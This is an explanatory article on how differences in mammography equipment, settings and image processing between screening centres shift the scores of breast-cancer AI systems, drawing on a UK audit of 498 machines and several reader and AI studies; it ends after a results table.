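# Differences in mammogram acquisition between screening centres and the evaluation of diagnostic AI

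## How mammograms differ between centres and why AI scores follow

A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast. Many countries offer one every few years to women without symptoms, because treatment works better when doctors find cancer early. Radiologists have traditionally read these images by eye. Some screening centres now also use AI systems, which give each examination a score for how strongly its images suggest cancer. The system flags any examination that scores at or above a fixed threshold.

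Two centres that X-ray the same breast will produce somewhat different images because they have different machines (X-ray units with their detectors and software), use different settings and employ staff with different habits. An AI system that worked well on one centre's images may therefore score another centre's differently. Sometimes all the scores shift up or down together, so the old threshold flags far too many or too few women, even though the system still ranks cancers above healthy breasts as reliably as before. In other cases the ranking itself gets worse, which changing the threshold cannot fix. Developers and health services test AI systems at several sites partly to catch such failures before patients depend on the results, but how well this works depends on what differs between the sites.

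### The screening examination

In England, for example, the NHS invites women for screening every three years from the age of 50 until their 71st birthday, according to *Breast screening pathway requirements*, the official description of the programme. A mammographer takes two images of each breast: a craniocaudal view, from above, and a mediolateral oblique view, from the side at a slant. Two readers then judge every examination. If they disagree about whether to invite the woman back, the case goes to arbitration, as Public Health England's *Arbitration guidance* calls it, where typically a third reader or a small group decides.

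Women whom the readers recall attend a clinic for a physical examination, more imaging and, if necessary, a needle biopsy. Most of them do not have cancer. Healthcare Management's *NHS England data reveals record breast screening level* gives 68,664 referrals for further checks in 2023–24 and 16,677 women with cancer, or roughly one in four. The following year the programme screened 2.15 million women aged 45 and over and found 19,291 cancers, a rate of 9.0 per 1,000, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026). The rarity of cancer in screening considerably affects the consequences of a misplaced threshold.

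Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. They make evaluation slow because a negative screen does not prove that a woman was cancer-free. Ideally, researchers wait for her next screen before counting her as cancer-free, which in England means three years.

In *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) mention using AI to help radiologists, to sort low-risk from high-risk examinations, and to replace human readers entirely. In each role, the images come from the same chain of equipment and people.

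### From the X-ray tube to the stored image

Acquisition starts with the mammographer, who lifts the breast onto the support table and draws as much tissue as possible into the field. The official English *Guidance for breast screening mammographers* lists what a good oblique view should show, including the chest muscle down to nipple level, the angle beneath the breast, and no skin folds that hide tissue. How well an image meets these criteria depends on the woman's build and the mammographer's skill and habits. Richli Meystre, Henner and colleagues (2019), in *Characterization of radiographers' mammography practice in five European countries*, collected answers from 140 radiographers. For the oblique view, 39% always set the machine at 45°, 32% always set it at 60°, and 25% fitted the angle to the woman's body. Only about a fifth of those invited replied, so the percentages are rough, but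 habits clearly differ. The angle affects how much muscle appears and which tissues overlap. Poor positioning can cut tissue off, and a large skin fold can also disrupt later image processing, changing how the rest of the breast looks.

A plastic paddle then presses the breast flat. This spreads the tissue out, reduces movement blur, lowers the dose and cuts down scatter, meaning X-rays that change direction inside the breast and reach the detector in the wrong place. Scatter adds a haze over the whole picture. Fico, Di Grezia and colleagues (2023), in *Breast Imaging Physics in Mammography (Part I)*, give the loss of contrast as

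C_s = C_0 / (1 + SPR)

where C_0 is the contrast without scatter and SPR is the number of scattered photons divided by the number that came straight through. With one scattered photon for every two direct ones, a third of the contrast goes. A thinner breast scatters less, so firm compression gives a crisper image. Here too practice varies. Half the radiographers in the survey by Richli Meystre and colleagues used a force of 8 to 11 kg and about a quarter used 11 to 15 kg; the lower range was usual in Switzerland and the higher one in Finland. Paddles also come in flat, flexible and curved versions. Each leaves the breast with a different thickness from front to back, and the machine's software corrects for this, with some effect on the grey levels.

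The voltage of the X-ray tube accelerates electrons into a metal anode, which gives off X-rays over a range of energies. The voltage sets the top of that range, and the metal determines where peaks appear within it, at 17.5 and 19.6 kiloelectronvolts (keV) for molybdenum and 20.2 and 22.7 keV for rhodium. A thin metal filter removes the weakest photons, which would add to the woman's dose without reaching the detector, and some of the most energetic ones. The mix of energies affects contrast because fat and glandular tissue differ much more in how they absorb low-energy X-rays than high-energy ones. Raising the voltage gets more of the beam through a thick or dense breast, but makes the grey levels of fat, gland and tumour more similar. No combination of anode and filter is best for every breast. For instance, the review *From Standard Establishment to Precision Intelligence* reports better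 images of thin breasts with a molybdenum anode.

Mammographers rarely choose these values by hand. In the five-country survey, 97% of the images used automatic exposure control. A modern machine fires a test pulse of a few milliseconds, estimates breast thickness from the height of the paddle and locates the most absorbent area. It then sets the anode, filter and voltage, followed by the exposure, which is the tube current multiplied by the time. Manufacturers use quite different rules for this step. Gennaro, Del Genio and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom-based analysis of variations in automatic exposure control across three mammography systems*, imaged the same stack of acrylic slabs, a stand-in for the breast, on one GE machine and two Hologic machines. The GE machine had two beams for ordinary mammograms: a molybdenum anode and filter at 26 kilovolts for stacks under 35 mm, and a rhodium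 anode with a silver filter at 34 kilovolts for anything thicker. The Hologic machines kept a tungsten anode and rhodium filter throughout and raised the voltage in steps as the stack grew. Two women whose breasts differ in thickness by a few millimetres can therefore get very different beams on a GE machine, but not on a Hologic one.

The team also measured the contrast-to-noise ratio, which compares the visibility of a small aluminium square with the random speckle around it. It averaged 19.4 on the GE machine and 7.4 on the Hologic ones, at average doses within about 10% of each other in GE's standard mode. The two manufacturers' unprocessed images therefore differ clearly, but the ratios do not mean that Hologic's images are less than half as good. GE's pixels have about twice the area, so each collects more photons and fluctuates less, and the team took its measurements before the images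 were processed for radiologists to view.

Exposure controls noise more directly than any other setting. A longer exposure collects more photons and gives a smoother image, but it also raises the dose and gives the breast more time to move. Centres have some control over exposure. On the GE machine, one optional mode raised the dose by 32.5% over the standard mode and another cut it by 24.0%, which raised and lowered the contrast-to-noise ratio by about 15%. A Siemens model offers a standard level and four alternatives between 80% and 125% of it, according to *Performance of dual-energy subtraction in contrast-enhanced mammography for three different manufacturers*. Two centres with identical machines can therefore produce images with different amounts of noise.

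An anti-scatter grid usually sits between the breast and the detector. Its fine strips let direct X-rays through and stop many of those arriving at an angle. This restores contrast, but the grid also absorbs some useful photons, so the exposure has to rise. Some Siemens machines leave the grid out for thinner breasts and subtract an estimate of the scatter in software. Both methods reduce the haze caused by scatter, but the remaining noise may look different.

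The detector, which turns X-rays into numbers, has two common designs. The GE Essential, described in *Study of DQE dependence with beam quality*, converts X-rays into light in a layer of caesium iodide and then converts the light into electric charge. Hologic's machines use selenium, which converts X-rays directly into charge. The two designs blur fine detail differently because light can spread slightly sideways before it is converted. Pixel size also limits detail, since a detector with pixels p millimetres wide can record at most 1/(2p) pairs of light and dark lines per millimetre. That limit is 5 pairs for GE's 100-micrometre pixels and about 7 for the 70-micrometre pixels in *Image Quality of Digital Direct Flat-Panel Mammography*. The difference matters most for microcalcifications, specks of calcium that are often only tens of micrometres across and can be the first sign of a tumour.

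The last step is software processing, where manufacturers and centres have the most freedom. The machine first corrects for dead detector elements and uneven sensitivity, which gives the for-processing image. This image has far more grey levels than the eye can distinguish, so the manufacturer's program compresses the range. It also adjusts contrast region by region, sharpens edges and suppresses noise to produce the for-presentation image. Goldring, Cooke and colleagues (2026), in *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare*, point out that each manufacturer has its own proprietary method, that several versions are often in use at the same time, and that some suppliers adjust the result to suit local readers' preferences. Mackenzie and colleagues report that most machines let a centre choose from up to six styles that look distinctly different, and their audit of 498 UK machines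 found a wide variety of settings in use.

*Radiomic features of breast parenchyma* (Sansone, Grassi and colleagues, 2021) examined how much this step changes an image by comparing both versions of the same exposures for 165 women in Naples. Of 74 standard texture measures, 66 differed significantly between the versions in dense tissue, and all 74 did in the rest of the breast. Significance in a paired comparison of this size does not show that the differences were large, and many of the measures still rose and fell together. The result for LIBRA, a program that outlines dense tissue, was more worrying. The dense area it found in one version had almost no relation to the area it found in the other (a correlation of −0.16). LIBRA was developed on images from Siemens and Hologic machines, while the Naples machine came from a third manufacturer, IMS Giotto. The unfamiliar machine may explain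 part of the failure, but that would also be a concern.

### Why the score changes with the image

AI systems for mammography almost always take the for-presentation image, because centres rarely store for-processing images and developers have few to train on. The AI system therefore receives an image that a manufacturer has optimised for human eyes, and that still reflects every earlier choice about how it was acquired and processed.

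Most of these AI systems are neural networks that compute a score from the pixel values. A patch may be brighter because the tissue is denser or because a software update has brightened patches of that kind. The network has no separate information about the cause, so it will respond to both alike unless its training images included enough examples of each. Developers try to include varied images, but these are hard to obtain. Goldring and colleagues examined data on about 40,000 women from six UK centres in OPTIMAM, a large research database. Hologic machines had taken 71% of the examinations, Siemens machines 21% and GE machines 7%. A single combination of Hologic software versions accounted for almost 46%. Such collections also become outdated, because gathering the images and confirming who had cancer takes years, while centres keep replacing and updating their machines.

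The number of images can also cause problems, because many AI systems expect exactly four. In that set, 7.6% of the women had more or fewer, for example because a mammographer had repeated a view or needed several images to cover a large breast. Local rules for choosing among the files determine what happens to those examinations.

### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians describe all this as distribution shift. Let X be the images from an examination and Y the diagnosis, cancer or no cancer. Together they have a joint probability distribution P(X, Y), which says how often each combination occurs. A shift exists when the distribution at the new centre differs from the one on which developers trained or tested the AI system:

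P_old(X, Y) ≠ P_new(X, Y)

That alone does not locate the change. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, add a third variable, Z, for the woman's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly. The disease affects the anatomy and the machine turns the anatomy into an image, so the whole process splits into three factors:

P(X, Y, Z) = P(X | Z) × P(Z | Y) × P(Y)

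- Acquisition shift is a change in P(X | Z). The same breast yields a different image. Everything in the chain above, from the angle of the oblique view to the sharpening filter, belongs here.
- Population shift is a change in P(Z), the mix of breasts. The new centre may screen older women or women with denser breasts.
- Prevalence shift is a change in P(Y), the share of examinations that contain cancer, while cancers and healthy breasts each look as they did before.

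Castro and colleagues define population shift for tasks in which someone assigns the label by looking at the image. But a biopsy settles the diagnosis of breast cancer, so a different mix of women changes P(Z | Y), the distribution of anatomy among healthy women and among women with cancer. Castro and colleagues use a separate term, manifestation shift, for a change in how a disease appears in the body.

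Research sets are an extreme example of prevalence shift. In the OPTIMAM selection, a fifth of the women had a malignant tumour, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in ordinary screening. Its compilers chose it to be rich in cancers, which is sensible for training but makes any flag rate (the share of examinations that the AI system flags) measured on it misleading.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, classify these shifts differently: they group acquisition and population shift as covariate shift and treat prevalence shift separately. They are concerned with remedies, because a correction that assumes only the share of cancers has changed can worsen the problem if the real cause is a new machine.

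In real data the shifts tend to occur together, because a new site has both different machines and different women. Castro and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a prostate scan model trained on sharp research scans of mostly younger men, then used in a clinic on blurrier scans of older men. If a training set mixes such groups, the model may learn that image quality predicts disease. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports a real case in mammography, where the patients at Emory University were younger than those at Duke University. Of the Emory cases, 27 out of 103 were malignant, compared with 36 out of 78 in the Duke test set and 447 out of 449 in a third collection. When a model does worse after such a move, the change of machines is only one possible cause. Compression also varies with the population. The average compressed thickness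 was 58.6 mm in Goldring and colleagues' set, mostly from the south of England, and 60.7 mm in the UK as a whole, and the exposure control responds to thickness.

Comparing site A with site B therefore gives weaker evidence about the effect of machines than it seems to. Better evidence comes from a centre that changes its machine or software while still screening much the same women.

### A worked example

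At a given threshold, an AI system's sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whose examinations it flags. Its specificity is the share of women without cancer whose examinations it does not flag, so the false-positive rate is 100% minus specificity. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen examination of a woman with cancer scores higher than one of a woman without cancer. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

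Suppose that healthy examinations have scores that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that cancers follow one with mean 2.5 and the same spread. The developer wants 5% false positives and so sets the threshold at 1.645, the point that 5% of a standard normal distribution exceeds. A cancer reaches it unless its score falls more than 0.855 below the cancer average, which gives a sensitivity of about 80%. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

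AUC = Φ(2.5 / √2) ≈ 0.96

A second centre might install the AI system and find that every score is 0.8 higher, perhaps because its machines sharpen images a little more. The threshold stays at 1.645. The table covers 10,000 women, 90 of them with cancer, in line with England's detection rate. (The true number would be slightly higher, since screening misses some cancers.) It also includes a centre where scores fall by 0.8, and one where cancers score only 1.5 on average while healthy examinations score as before.

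| Scores at the new centre | False positives | Sensitivity | AUC | Examinations flagged | Cancers not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5% | 80% | 0.96 | about 570 | 18 |
| All 0.8 higher | 20% | 95% | 0.96 | about 2,060 | 4 |
| All 0.8 lower | 0.7% | 52% | 0.96 | about 120 | 43 |
| Cancers 1.0 lower, healthy unchanged | 5% | 44% | 0.86 | about 535 | 50 |

Shifting every score by the same amount does not change the AUC, because the gap of 2.5 between the groups remains. Nor does any other distortion that preserves the order of the examinations. But if the threshold stays fixed, an upward shift gives a centre's readers more than three times as many flags to review, while a downward shift reduces their workload but more than doubles the number of unflagged cancers. This threshold failure also occurs with real mammograms. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition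 shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) found that their model's AUC carried over to new machines, but the balance of sensitivity and specificity at the fixed threshold did not. In principle, the fix is simple. If scores are 0.8 higher, raising the threshold to 2.445 restores the original 5% and 80%.

Pooling results from several centres can hide the problem. If half of the examinations come from the original centre and half from the centre whose scores are 0.8 higher, the pooled AUC is still about 0.95.

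The last row of the table shows a ranking failure, in which the scores of examinations with and without cancer overlap more. This might happen if noise hid small calcifications, or if smoothing made the ragged edge of a tumour look like the clean outline of a cyst. Lowering the threshold to 0.645 would restore 80% sensitivity, but the false positive rate would be 26% and about 2,640 examinations would be flagged. Recalibration will not fix this, because the information that separated these cancers from healthy tissue is either missing from the image or in a form the AI system cannot use. Real shifts are seldom this simple, and a new machine could well move the scores and increase the overlap at the same time.

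The flag rate is the easiest measure for a centre to monitor because it requires no diagnoses, but it doesn't reliably show which failure has occurred. In the example, the ranking failure lowers the flag rate from 5.7% to 5.4%, which few people would notice, while sensitivity drops by almost half. A jump to 20% is obvious, but it could result from a shift of 0.8 in the scores or from a collection like the OPTIMAM selection, in which a fifth of the women have cancer and the AI system is working as its developer intended. Telling these cases apart with certainty requires knowing which women had cancer, which can take up to three years for interval cancers.

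## An audit of 498 UK mammography machines

The amount of acquisition shift an AI system is exposed to in practice depends on how differently centres have set up their machines. Mackenzie and colleagues examined these differences in the UK by collecting DICOM headers, which are stored with each image and record the machine, its settings and its software version.

The audit used images of a test object rather than patients. Medical physicists routinely check screening machines with a TORMAM, a test object whose structures imitate breast tissue, and many keep the images. The team asked 35 medical physics services for the header data from these images, and 28 sent some. It kept the most recent for-presentation image from each machine between January 2023 and February 2024. This covered 498 machines, most of the machines in the UK screening programme.

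The DICOM standard defines most header fields but leaves some for manufacturers to use as they like, and manufacturers store their processing settings in different places. To extract the settings, the team started with 93 candidate fields and narrowed them to the few that described the machine, the exposure and the processing.

| Model | Machines | Software versions | Processing versions or settings |
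|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm Amulet | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| GE Essential | 19 | 6 | 3 |
| GE Pristina | 116 | 4 | 3 |
| Hologic Selenia Dimensions | 126 | 7 | 4 |
| Hologic 3Dimensions | 155 | 4 | 5 |
| Siemens Inspiration | 43 | 6 | 10 |
| Siemens Revelation | 32 | 2 | 6 |

A model's market share is a poor guide to how much its software and settings vary between machines. The 43 Siemens Inspirations had twice as many different processing settings as the 155 Hologic 3Dimensions, and no two of the seven Fujifilm machines ran the same software. Comparisons between manufacturers are rough, though, because a "setting" is a named style on some machines and a long string of parameters on others.

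### Processing, dose and hardware

Of the GE Pristina machines, 74 used a contrast style called eContrast 3, 40 used eContrast 4 and one used eContrast 6. GE machines also sharpen the image at one of three levels, which were used on 81, 32 and 18 machines. The table's figures for GE seem to cover only the contrast styles, so the number of distinct combinations of contrast and sharpening is probably higher.

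Siemens calls some of its processing styles "flavours". The team found Flavor 0 on 18 machines and Flavor 1 on 30, with two generations of each still in use. Many Inspirations instead had a contrast level between standard and high. One centre's processing was labelled with the centre's own name in the header, and its parameters were unlike those of any other Siemens machine in the audit. Mackenzie and colleagues compared an image from this centre with one from an Inspiration elsewhere set to high contrast. Both machines ran the same software version and imaged the same TORMAM at similar exposures, yet the material simulating glandular tissue had clearly different contrast and grey levels. A developer who knows only the model and software version therefore cannot be sure how a machine processes its images.

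Fujifilm's machines seem to be configured site by site, since the five centres with them all used different settings. The settings can also change over time. Two images of one TORMAM, taken five months apart on the same Amulet, differ visibly in contrast because the software and processing had changed in between. The beam was almost the same (28 kilovolts, then 29, with nearly equal exposure).

Dose varied most on Siemens machines, where a centre can ask the engineer to set the automatic exposure control above or below the manufacturer's standard. Of 75 machines, only 25 were at the standard level. Another 45 were above it, including eight at 150%, and five were below it, the lowest at 80%. Random fluctuation in a photon count grows with the square root of the count, so relative noise falls as 1/√dose. If photon fluctuations are the main source of noise, a machine at 150% produces images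 with about 18% less relative noise than one at 100%. This calculation does not apply to the five low-dose machines, because they all used Siemens's gridless mode, which needs less dose.

GE's machines were more uniform, with 116 at the standard dose, 19 at a higher one and none at the low setting. These figures are slightly less reliable because staff can set the GE dose by hand for a single exposure, and whoever tested the machine may have done so.

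Some differences were physical. Hologic has replaced its older cellular anti-scatter grid with a more conventional one made of parallel lines. All of the 3Dimensions machines had the linear grid, while 78% of the Selenia Dimensions still had the cellular one. The two grids may produce images with different noise patterns or contrast. The headers also listed many compression paddles, in two main sizes and several shapes. None of the Hologic tests used the company's curved paddle, although centres probably use it on patients, so the audit likely understates the variety of paddles.

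### What one software release can change

Mackenzie and colleagues used Hologic's release notes and records from the Dutch evaluation programme to find out what had changed between versions. Version 1.5.1 altered the contrast and brightness of images of breasts with implants. Version 1.9.2 changed the processing for one size of curved paddle. Version 1.10.0.412, which also changed an AI system's scores in Aberdeen, did more:

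- it raised the dose for breasts up to 50 mm thick
- it offered an optional new treatment of the breast edge, which makes the white line along the skin less prominent
- it offered optional masking of implants

Since two of these changes are optional, machines with identical version numbers can still produce different images.

The team points out that manufacturers' notes are not always complete, and a later Hologic release is an example. Hologic's *Selenia Dimensions and 3Dimensions Systems Customer Release Notes* (2023) cover version 1.12 and its 3Dimensions counterpart, version 2.3. They list only two items under image presentation, a fix for a shadow beside the needle in contrast-enhanced biopsy images and faster processing of implant views. After upgrading from certain earlier versions, US sites had to repeat a test-object image, signal-to-noise and contrast-to-noise measurements, and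 a printer check. Hologic did not require a medical physicist to do any testing.

In August 2024, Hologic's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2024) warned customers that the same release could blur images made with C-View, a program that computes an ordinary-looking flat mammogram from a tomosynthesis scan (a series of X-rays taken from different angles). Hologic had received eight complaints and said that the loss of quality might lead to misdiagnosis. The blur was a fault rather than a planned change, and it affected only the computed images. Users could see this blur and report it, but nobody will complain about a change too subtle for radiologists to notice, and the quality checks in the release notes do not include running an AI system on the new images.

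Releases like these come fairly often. Hologic's document archive, *3Dimensions Mammography System*, has notes for six versions from 1.9.1 to 1.12, the first dated June 2018 and the last July 2023. Centres do not all install them promptly. Mackenzie and colleagues tracked software versions on 26 Hologic machines using 410 test images that one medical physics department had saved between 2011 and 2024. Each of the two Hologic models had between two and six versions in use at any one time. Some versions disappeared after a year or two, while version 1.8.3.63 was still in use after ten years, when the record ended.

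The processing field in the headers grew from 11 entries in the earliest versions to 145 in the latest. Within a group of neighbouring versions, the team found up to five combinations of values. Nobody outside Hologic can easily tell what most of these entries do, so some of the combinations may make no visible difference.

As centres replace their machines, developers' image collections become outdated. The dominant software combination in the OPTIMAM selection examined by Goldring and colleagues belonged to the Lorad Selenia, a Hologic model. Counting its other software versions, that model was used for more than half of the examinations, but it is not among the seven models in the audit. An AI system trained on that selection would have learned mostly from images taken on a model that UK centres had largely, if not entirely, stopped using by 2023.

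### From settings to detected cancers

The audit is strong evidence that UK machines are set up in many ways, but it does not show how many of those differences would affect an AI system's output. Mackenzie and colleagues did not measure how much clinical images differed or run an AI system on any images; they name AI scores as their next step. The TORMAM test object does not closely imitate a breast, and because image processing adapts to what is in the picture, a setting that changes the test object's appearance may have a larger or smaller effect on real tissue. Some image headers were also incomplete, and even complete ones can contain errors.

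Older experiments with human readers give some idea of how image processing alone can affect lesion detection. Most of them took one set of exposures, processed it in several ways and asked readers to mark and rate anything suspicious. The usual figure of merit measures ranking, as the AUC does. It is the probability that a real lesion gets a higher rating than the most suspicious false mark on a normal image.

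Zanca, Van Ongeval and colleagues (2008), in *Performance evaluation of image processing algorithms in digital mammography*, took for-processing images of 200 normal mammograms, added simulated clusters of microcalcifications to half of them, and ran the whole set through five commercial processing programs. The average figure of merit for five readers ranged from 0.703 to 0.758 across the programs, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The lowest and highest scores both belonged to Siemens programs (OpView1 and OpView2, respectively), so the largest difference was between two programs from the same manufacturer.

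The effect of image processing depends on the type of cancer. Warren, Cooke and colleagues (2013), in *Effect of image processing version on detection of non-calcification cancers*, compared Hologic's default processing with a low-contrast version and a version with no enhancement, which imitated film. Seven readers did about equally well with all three on 80 cancers without calcifications. But in results the group published the following year, which included simulated calcification clusters, the figure of merit fell from 0.652 with the default to 0.628 with low contrast and 0.612 with the film-like version, as Yee reported in *Standard mammography image processing best for calcifications*. Readers also made 15% more false calcification marks on the film-like images. Hologic had developed the two weaker versions for research only, so the experiment does not show what happens when a centre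 switches between settings that are in clinical use.

Image processing can also cause readers to miss soft-tissue cancers. Mackenzie and colleagues cite later work in which six readers searched 349 images in a standard style and in one with added enhancement. The readers did equally well on calcifications with both styles, but their figure of merit for soft-tissue lesions was 0.81 with the standard style and 0.78 with the enhanced one. The enhanced images had the high-contrast look that radiologists often prefer, which is a reason not to choose settings by preference alone.

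These are all fairly modest ranking effects. Processing may also shift a reader's threshold. *Digital mammo local contrast optimization boosts recalls* (AuntMinnieEurope, 2011) describes a Dutch study led by Roelant Visser, which found that one way of boosting local contrast may make breast tissue look more suspicious while diagnostic accuracy stays about the same. An AI system with a fixed threshold fails in a similar way when its scores all rise together. However, a radiologist can get used to a new look after a few weeks of feedback, while someone has to change the AI system's threshold.

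None of this predicts how a particular AI system will respond to a given setting. A difference that bothers radiologists may not affect a network's output, while one they cannot see may change it substantially.

### The case for training on for-processing images

Mackenzie and colleagues see a strong argument for training AI systems on for-processing images. The manufacturer's processing probably discards or hides some information that software could use. For-processing images should also change less over time, since a new contrast style or sharpening level would not affect them.

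Human readers, like the LIBRA program in Naples, can measure breast density differently on the raw and processed versions of an image. *Mammographic density assessed on paired raw and processed digital images* compares readers' measurements on both versions of the same mammograms. Readers generally measured higher density on the processed version, perhaps because processing accentuates the breast edge and the transitions between light and dark. But the size of the difference, and sometimes its direction, depended on the reader and the type of machine, so subtracting a fixed amount would not have removed it.

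The change would remove only part of the acquisition shift, because for-processing images still depend on the beam, dose, grid, paddle and detector. For example, the higher dose for thinner breasts in Hologic's version 1.10.0.412 would reduce noise in these images. Mackenzie and colleagues also note that past updates have changed the flat-fielding method, which corrects for uneven detector sensitivity, so an update could still alter for-processing images.

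Centres seldom store for-processing images, which is a practical obstacle to using them for AI. This is not always a limitation of the machines. According to Hologic's *Selenia Dimensions/3Dimensions DICOM Conformance Statement for AWS* (2023), the company's workstations can send these images to networked storage. Centres would have to start saving them and set up a way to send them to the AI system while radiologists continue to see the processed versions. Developers would also have to wait about three years, until the next round of screening, to confirm which of the newly stored examinations were normal.

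## The effect of beam settings, dose and compression on AI

In *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025), a team led by William Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston compared recorded settings with AI errors, which the UK audit had not done. The team used 28,278 screening mammograms of 22,626 women, taken in one health system between December 2010 and 2019. Of these examinations, 324 led to a diagnosis of breast cancer within a year.

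The AI systems came from the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge, a public competition held in 2016 and 2017. The team tested the 11 best entries and an ensemble that combines several models into one score. It looked at seven parameters:

- the version of the machine
- tube voltage
- exposure delivered
- relative exposure, the machine's own index of how much radiation reached the detector
- paddle size
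- compression force
- breast thickness

The team estimated how the AI's sensitivity and specificity changed with each parameter, after adjusting for several clinical factors. It did the same for the radiologists who had read the examinations.

The largest differences were about 10 percentage points in sensitivity and 5 in specificity. Higher exposure was clearly associated with lower specificity for the AI ensemble, by 4.5 points per standard deviation, but the radiologists' specificity hardly changed (P = 0.44). With greater compression force, the radiologists' specificity was 1.3 points lower per standard deviation, while the ensemble's showed no clear change (P = 0.60). AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* reports that voltage affected the ensemble and radiologists similarly, with slightly higher specificity at higher voltages and little difference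 in sensitivity.

AuntMinnie gives the ensemble's sensitivity and specificity as 76.9% each, compared with 79.3% and 88.7% for the radiologists. The identical AI figures may reflect how the team chose the threshold, or one may be an error. At that specificity, the ensemble would flag about 2,300 healthy women in every 10,000 screened, and a 4.5-point drop in specificity would add roughly 450. These are old competition models, so their results do not apply to the AI systems that centres buy today.

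The specificity results are more reliable than the sensitivity results because they rest on almost 28,000 examinations without cancer, while the sensitivity results rest on 324 cancers. The 95% margin of error around the sensitivity of 76.9% is about 4.6 percentage points, and dividing the cancers by machine setting would widen it. A loss of specificity could mean that all the scores rose together or that the AI got worse at ranking examinations with cancer above those without.

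### Why exposure is partly a measure of the breast

It would be strange if more radiation made AI worse, since a longer exposure gives a less noisy image of the same breast. The likely explanation is that these were different breasts. X-rays weaken exponentially on their way through tissue:

I = I₀ × e^(−μt)

Here I₀ is the intensity entering the breast, I is the intensity leaving it, t is the thickness and μ is the attenuation coefficient, which is higher for glandular tissue than for fat. Automatic exposure control is designed to give the detector a suitable signal, so it has to raise the exposure roughly in proportion to e^(μt). If μ is 0.6 per centimetre, a plausible value for mixed tissue, one more centimetre of breast needs about 1.8 times the exposure. The machine may raise the voltage to make up part of this increase. A denser breast of the same thickness also needs more exposure.

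In patient data, a high exposure often means that the breast was thick or dense, and the image may be no less noisy than other images. Dense tissue can hide tumours, and overlapping strands of it can look like a tumour. Density alone could therefore cause an AI system to make more errors at high exposures, which would confound estimates of the effect of exposure itself.

Other beam settings also depend on breast thickness. *Incorporating Robustness to Imaging Physics into Radiomic Feature Selection for Breast Cancer* reports that Hologic's exposure tables assign the rhodium filter to breasts between 40 and 60 mm thick, although the machine also has a silver filter. GE machines take most of their images at two fixed voltages, according to *Predicting the quality of digital mammography from the perspective of detectability*. At a centre with only GE machines, comparing AI performance at these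 two voltages would largely mean comparing thin breasts with thick ones.

A simple regression shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that, at a given breast density, each standard deviation of exposure adds b points to the false-positive rate. At a given exposure, each standard deviation of density adds c points. If r is the correlation between exposure and density, a regression that leaves out density will estimate the effect of exposure as

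b + r × c

With b = 0, r = 0.5 and c = 9, the estimate is 4.5 points, even though the beam has no effect. These inputs are invented, and Lotter's team adjusted for clinical factors. But adjustment removes only the confounding that the recorded factors capture. In the same example, if 70% of the variation in recorded density is real and the rest is measurement error, a regression that includes recorded density still gives an estimated exposure effect of about 1.6 points.

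The radiologists' results provide a partial check, since they read the same examinations. If breasts imaged at high exposure were simply harder to read, the radiologists' specificity should have fallen too. It did not, which suggests a weakness specific to the AI models, though the models could be struggling with dense tissue rather than with the beam. Radiologists in routine screening can usually compare a woman's images with her earlier ones and see that an odd-looking patch has been there for years.

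The 4.5 points are also poor evidence of what would happen if a centre changed its dose level, for instance within the 80–150% range that Mackenzie and colleagues found on Siemens machines. Most of the variation in exposure among patients at one health system probably comes from differences between their breasts, whereas a change in dose level affects images of the same breast.

### An early attempt to isolate the machine

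Three years before Lotter's study, Kilim, Olar and colleagues (2022), in *Physical imaging parameter variation drives domain shift*, designed their study to rule out the other explanations. They had 35,090 images with recorded settings from the national screening programme at three Hungarian hospitals. Their network sorted women into those under and over 58 instead of looking for cancer. Age is known exactly, so differences between hospitals in how doctors label images could not affect the result.

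The team trained the network on 2,000 images from hospital A, which had a GE machine, then tested it on sets of 300 images from hospital B, with the same GE model but different software, and hospital C, with a Siemens machine. Accuracy was 5–10% lower than on new images from hospital A. The team also reduced 12 recorded parameters to two combined measures and used these to calculate each test set's distance from the training images. When it divided hospital C's images into three groups by distance, accuracy was lower in the more distant groups. Images from the same hospital or manufacturer may therefore vary a good deal in ways that affect a network.

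This is early evidence, and weaker than the paper's title suggests. The 12 parameters include breast thickness, compression force and dose, all of which depend partly on the woman. The proportion of the image filled by breast tissue also varied along one of the two combined measures, so "distance" partly reflects differences in breast size. Restricting the study to one country's screening programme doesn't remove such differences between hospitals, or between groups of women within a hospital. A separate program correctly predicted the age group from the settings alone in 56.75% of cases, a little better than chance. The parameters did not include Siemens's image processing, which may have caused some of the loss at hospital C.

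Kilim and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how large the effect would be for cancer detection. They also shrank each image from about 3,000 by 4,000 pixels to 244 by 244. That resolution is enough to estimate density, but it loses most of the fine detail that a cancer detector needs.

### Changing the image but not the breast

Comparing the same breast at every setting removes confounding. Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands did this by adding faults to existing mammograms, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Mammographic image quality impacts performance of AI more than radiologists* (2025). They used 80 mammograms, of which 40 showed cancer, 20 showed benign findings and 20 were normal. The faults were blur, too much contrast, too little contrast, random noise from a shortage of photons, and correlated noise, in which neighbouring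 pixels vary together. Each fault had a mild version that radiologists would barely accept and a stronger, still realistic version that they would reject.

Thirteen breast radiologists from five countries and two commercial AI systems scored the images. The team set each AI system's threshold so that its specificity on the reference images matched the radiologists'.

| | Radiologists | AI system A | AI system B |
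|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, reference images | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| AUC, acceptable quality | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| AUC, unacceptable quality | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Same recall decision, acceptable quality | 83% | 75% | 80% |
| Same recall decision, unacceptable quality | 82% | 68% | 78% |

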